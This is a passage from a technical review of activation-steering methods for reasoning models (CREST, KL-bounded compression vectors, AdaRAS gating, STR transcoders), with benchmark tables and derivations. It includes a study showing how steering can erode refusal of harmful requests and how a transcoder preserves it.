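| R1-distilled Qwen 32B, LiveCodeBench | 56.3% | 59.3% | 10,830 | 9,541 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B, GPQA-Diamond | 32.3% | 40.9% | 7,600 | 6,627 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B, calendar planning | 77.1% | 78.7% | 3,145 | 2,507 |
| Qwen3 30B, LiveCodeBench | 66.5% | 73.1% | 15,307 | 15,317 |
| Qwen3 30B, GPQA-Diamond | 70.2% | 70.2% | 7,013 | 6,592 |
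| Qwen3 30B, calendar planning | 66.2% | 68.1% | 5,869 | 5,767 |

Accuracy did not fall on any of these tests, which is some of the best evidence that a vector derived from mathematics can leave other reasoning intact. The largest gain for the distilled model is doubtful, because its unsteered score of 32.3% on GPQA-Diamond is far below the 55.6% that a smaller model of the same family reached in the RAAS experiments. Steering may have raised the score partly by making the model give its answers in a form the grader could read.

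The results on small contests also vary between runs. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 20% to 30% in one comparison and from 17.0% to 20.3% in another.

CREST suppresses every kind of non-linear step, including the checks that repair errors. None of the tests measured whether the models became worse at recovering from a planted mistake. All the tests used reasoning problems, so they don't show how CREST affects ordinary conversation.

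### Limiting the strength

Another approach is to limit KL divergence, which restricts the total change in next-token probabilities without specifying which features to protect. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) do this in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, which uses steering to shorten reasoning traces. They train a single vector on 100 pairs of verbose and concise traces, with an objective that favours the concise ones, while keeping the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models within a set limit.

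The trained vector cut the number of tokens by up to 69.4% while maintaining accuracy. The tests used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on four sets of math problems and the programming problems in LiveCodeBench.

An earlier version of the paper, *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025), applies the limit after the vector has been found. Its derivation converts a KL limit into a steering strength. Adding γv to an activation, where v has length 1, changes the token scores by roughly γJv. The matrix J holds how fast each score changes with each number in the activation. The length of Jv, written a, measures how fast the scores change as the activation moves along v.

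The KL divergence between two softmax distributions is at most a quarter of the squared length of the change in scores. To keep it below a limit ε, it is therefore enough that

¼γ²a² ≤ ε, or γ ≤ 2√ε / a

With the paper's limit of ε = 0.001 and a = 0.2, the largest strength is about 0.32. For a vector that changes the scores twice as fast, it is half that. The full formula corrects this simple estimate, which is slightly too high because the layers above the push are not linear.

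These are the results of the 2025 version:

| Model | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 88.8% → 89.0% | 3,984 → 1,543 | 88.6% → 88.6% | 1,080 → 536 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 89.2% → 89.2% | 3,554 → 2,353 | 89.1% → 89.3% | 2,610 → 850 |
| QwQ 32B | 93.8% → 94.2% | 4,508 → 2,222 | 96.5% → 96.4% | 1,530 → 830 |

Token use falls by 34 to 67%, and accuracy hardly changes. A prompt asking for short drafts did nearly as well with the Qwen model on MATH-500, where it led to 1,852 tokens and 88.2% accuracy. With the Llama model, the prompt reduced token use much less, to 3,028.

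The formula gave a strength of 0.275 for the Qwen model and 0.50 for QwQ. In a sweep of the Qwen model on MATH-500, accuracy stayed almost level up to about 0.275 and had dropped clearly by 0.5. Using QwQ's strength on the Qwen model could therefore have lowered its accuracy, and the KL limit avoided this. However, the sweep covered only one model and one test.

The limit is tight for such a large effect. Suppose "Wait" has a probability of 24% and steering lowers only its score. A divergence of 0.001 allows the probability to fall only to about 22%. Yet the steered Qwen model wrote less than half as much on MATH-500. Small changes can add up because a trace contains many points where the model might start another check.

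Alternatively, the real divergence may have exceeded the limit. The derivation covers only a push at a single token position. If a program steers at every position, attention in the later layers also reads the altered activations of earlier tokens, and the formula leaves this out. Measuring the divergence along real steered traces would show which explanation is right.

Even a limit that holds exactly has the weaknesses of KL divergence described earlier. It doesn't account for what changes, and small divergences add up over a long trace. Limiting the total divergence over a whole trace, or setting a stricter limit at tokens where the model is about to check its work, would protect reasoning more directly.

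### Steering only when failure seems likely

Steering can't make a right answer wrong if it isn't applied. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* presents a method called AdaRAS that applies steering selectively, after early experiments in which steering corrected some wrong answers but made some right ones wrong.

AdaRAS steers individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. To choose them, the researchers sampled correct and incorrect traces for the same problems and compared each neuron's average activation in the two groups. They kept neurons whose average was positive in one group and negative in the other, then selected those with the largest difference. Performance was best with about 50 neurons, or 0.03% of the total. With 2,000 neurons, accuracy on AIME 2024 was about 6 points lower.

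Before the model writes anything, a classifier uses the activations from the prompt to predict whether the model will fail. The program steers only if the classifier predicts failure. On AIME problems, the classifier's ROC-AUC was 0.83, where guessing scores 0.5.

The main tests used Qwen3-1.7B. The reported percentages correspond to 23 test problems from AIME 2024 and 22 from AIME 2025, which makes the results easier to read as counts:

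| Method | Solved, AIME 2024 | Solved, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 of 23 | 9 of 22 |
| Random neurons | 8 of 23 | 6 of 22 |
| AdaRAS without the gate | 13 of 23 | 10 of 22 |
| AdaRAS with the gate | 14 of 23 | 12 of 22 |

The gate added one correct answer on the first contest and two on the second. These gains are in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

A simple calculation shows how much a gate can add. Suppose that constant steering would repair R wrong answers and break B right ones. Let t be the share of failing problems that the gate correctly flags, and f the share of solvable problems that it flags by mistake. If these rates also hold for the problems that steering would repair or break, the net gain is

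tR − fB

Take 100 problems on which constant steering repairs 10 answers and breaks 5. The two middle rows show two thresholds for the same classifier. Both fit a ROC-AUC of about 0.83 if its scores follow bell curves of equal width:

| Gate | Failures flagged (t) | Successes flagged (f) | Repaired | Broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always steer | 100% | 100% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Strict threshold | 53% | 10% | 5.3 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
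| Looser threshold | 80% | 30% | 8 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Perfect gate | 100% | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The looser threshold gains 1.5 more answers than constant steering, while the strict one does slightly worse than constant steering because it misses too many repairs. Even a perfect gate can gain at most the 10 answers that steering can repair. The gate is less useful when steering breaks few answers. If constant steering broke only 1, it would gain 9, while the looser threshold would gain 7.7.

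Real gates may do worse than this. The answers that steering can repair or break probably come from borderline problems, which the model solves in some attempts but not in others. Failure is also hardest to predict on these problems. This could help explain why Liu found that steering only when a probe signalled trouble brought no significant improvement, and why Vitenko's probe for useful checks did no better than chance.

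The AdaRAS gate is also limited because it makes only one prediction for the whole trace. If it predicts failure, the program steers every step, including those the model would have got right. RAAS and MAGS check again as the model writes, which can protect correct steps within a failing trace but requires a signal that works partway through the trace.

The neurons themselves transferred well from mathematics to programming. Steering with those found on AIME problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on two programming tests, from 77.2% to 80.5% on HumanEval and from 68.8% to 72.8% on MBPP. These results are encouraging for code, but the experiments covered only mathematics and programming. A gate trained on contest problems might switch the steering on or off almost arbitrarily when the model is asked to summarise a contract, because what the gate learned has no obvious meaning for that task.

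### Naming the behaviours to keep

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR* (Supervised Transcoder Replacement), train protection for a particular behaviour into the part of the model that receives the steering. A transcoder is a wide network that imitates an MLP block but uses only a few of its many internal features at a time. In an ordinary MLP block, the same neuron often serves several behaviours, so changing it for one affects the others. The wider, sparser transcoder is meant to keep those behaviours separate.

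The researchers replace one MLP block with a transcoder and train it together with a temporary steering vector, leaving the rest of the model frozen. The loss has three equally weighted parts:

L = L_target + L_protect + L_off

The first part rewards the target behaviour while steering is on. The second is the KL divergence from the original, unsteered model on examples of the protected behaviour, also with steering on. The third is the KL divergence from the original model with steering off, averaged over target examples, protected examples and general text.

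After training, the researchers discard the temporary vector and freeze the transcoder. They can then build a new vector with an ordinary method, such as difference of means, and apply it to 256 of the transcoder's features. This method needs no protection term of its own.

In the experiments, the target was willingness to accept correction, and the protected behaviour was refusal of harmful requests. The table shows results for difference-of-means vectors. The target score is the average probability of the answer that accepts correction. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled on three test sets not used in training.

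| Model | Condition | Target score | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Unsteered | 77.1% | 11.4% |
| | Steered | 80.3% | 45.9% |
| | Steered, with STR | 79.5% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsteered | 76.7% | 17.2% |
| | Steered | 83.2% | 25.8% |
| | Steered, with STR | 82.2% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Unsteered | 73.2% | 10.9% |
| | Steered | 81.5% | 32.8% |
| | Steered, with STR | 84.1% | 12.3% |

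Ordinary steering made all three models comply with more harmful requests, even though the vector was unrelated to harm. STR removed most or all of this increase. The test sets were new, which shows that the training protected refusal in general, not just on the examples it used.

Protecting refusal through the vector alone worked less well on the Gemma models. Yu and colleagues tried OPIUM, which adjusts the vector so that it changes activations on target prompts but not on protected ones. Without the transcoder, harmful compliance was still 38.9% in the smaller Gemma model and 26.3% in the larger. In Llama, harmful compliance was 17.4%, about the same as without steering.

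STR changes the model somewhat even with steering off. The transcoder alone raised the larger Gemma model's target score from 73.2% to 78.2%, nearly half of the total gain. Training had evidently built part of the target behaviour into the new weights.

Steering also had a smaller effect on the target once the transcoder was in place. In the smaller Gemma model, it added 1.0 point to the target score, compared with 3.2 points in the original, so some of the protection there may come from weaker steering. Weaker steering can't explain the protection in the larger Gemma model, where steering with STR kept about 70% of its original effect on the target but only about 5% of its effect on harmful compliance.

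Behaviours that nobody specified get much less protection. The loss compares the model with the original on general text, but only when steering is off. If steering also changes features used for arithmetic, and neither the target examples nor the protected ones involve arithmetic, the loss is the same whether or not the model can still add. Training could even favour such side effects, because the loss doesn't penalise using features outside the protected behaviour to produce the target behaviour.

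The transcoder's sparse features might reduce interference with unnamed behaviours anyway, but Yu and colleagues report no tests of general capability with steering on. Raj's capability budget had a similar gap, and the losses on GSM8K occurred there. Adding general text to the second part of the loss would partly address this, because the steered model would also have to stay close to the original on that text.

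To use STR against wrong turns, a researcher would have to specify which backtracking is useful. Traces with planted errors, like those of von Recum and colleagues, could supply examples. The protected behaviour would be the original model's continuation when it detects and corrects the error, and the target would be fewer loops or abandoned answers. The examples would have to be long because a correction can begin thousands of tokens after the prompt, whereas Yu and colleagues compared the models on answers of at most 128 tokens during training.
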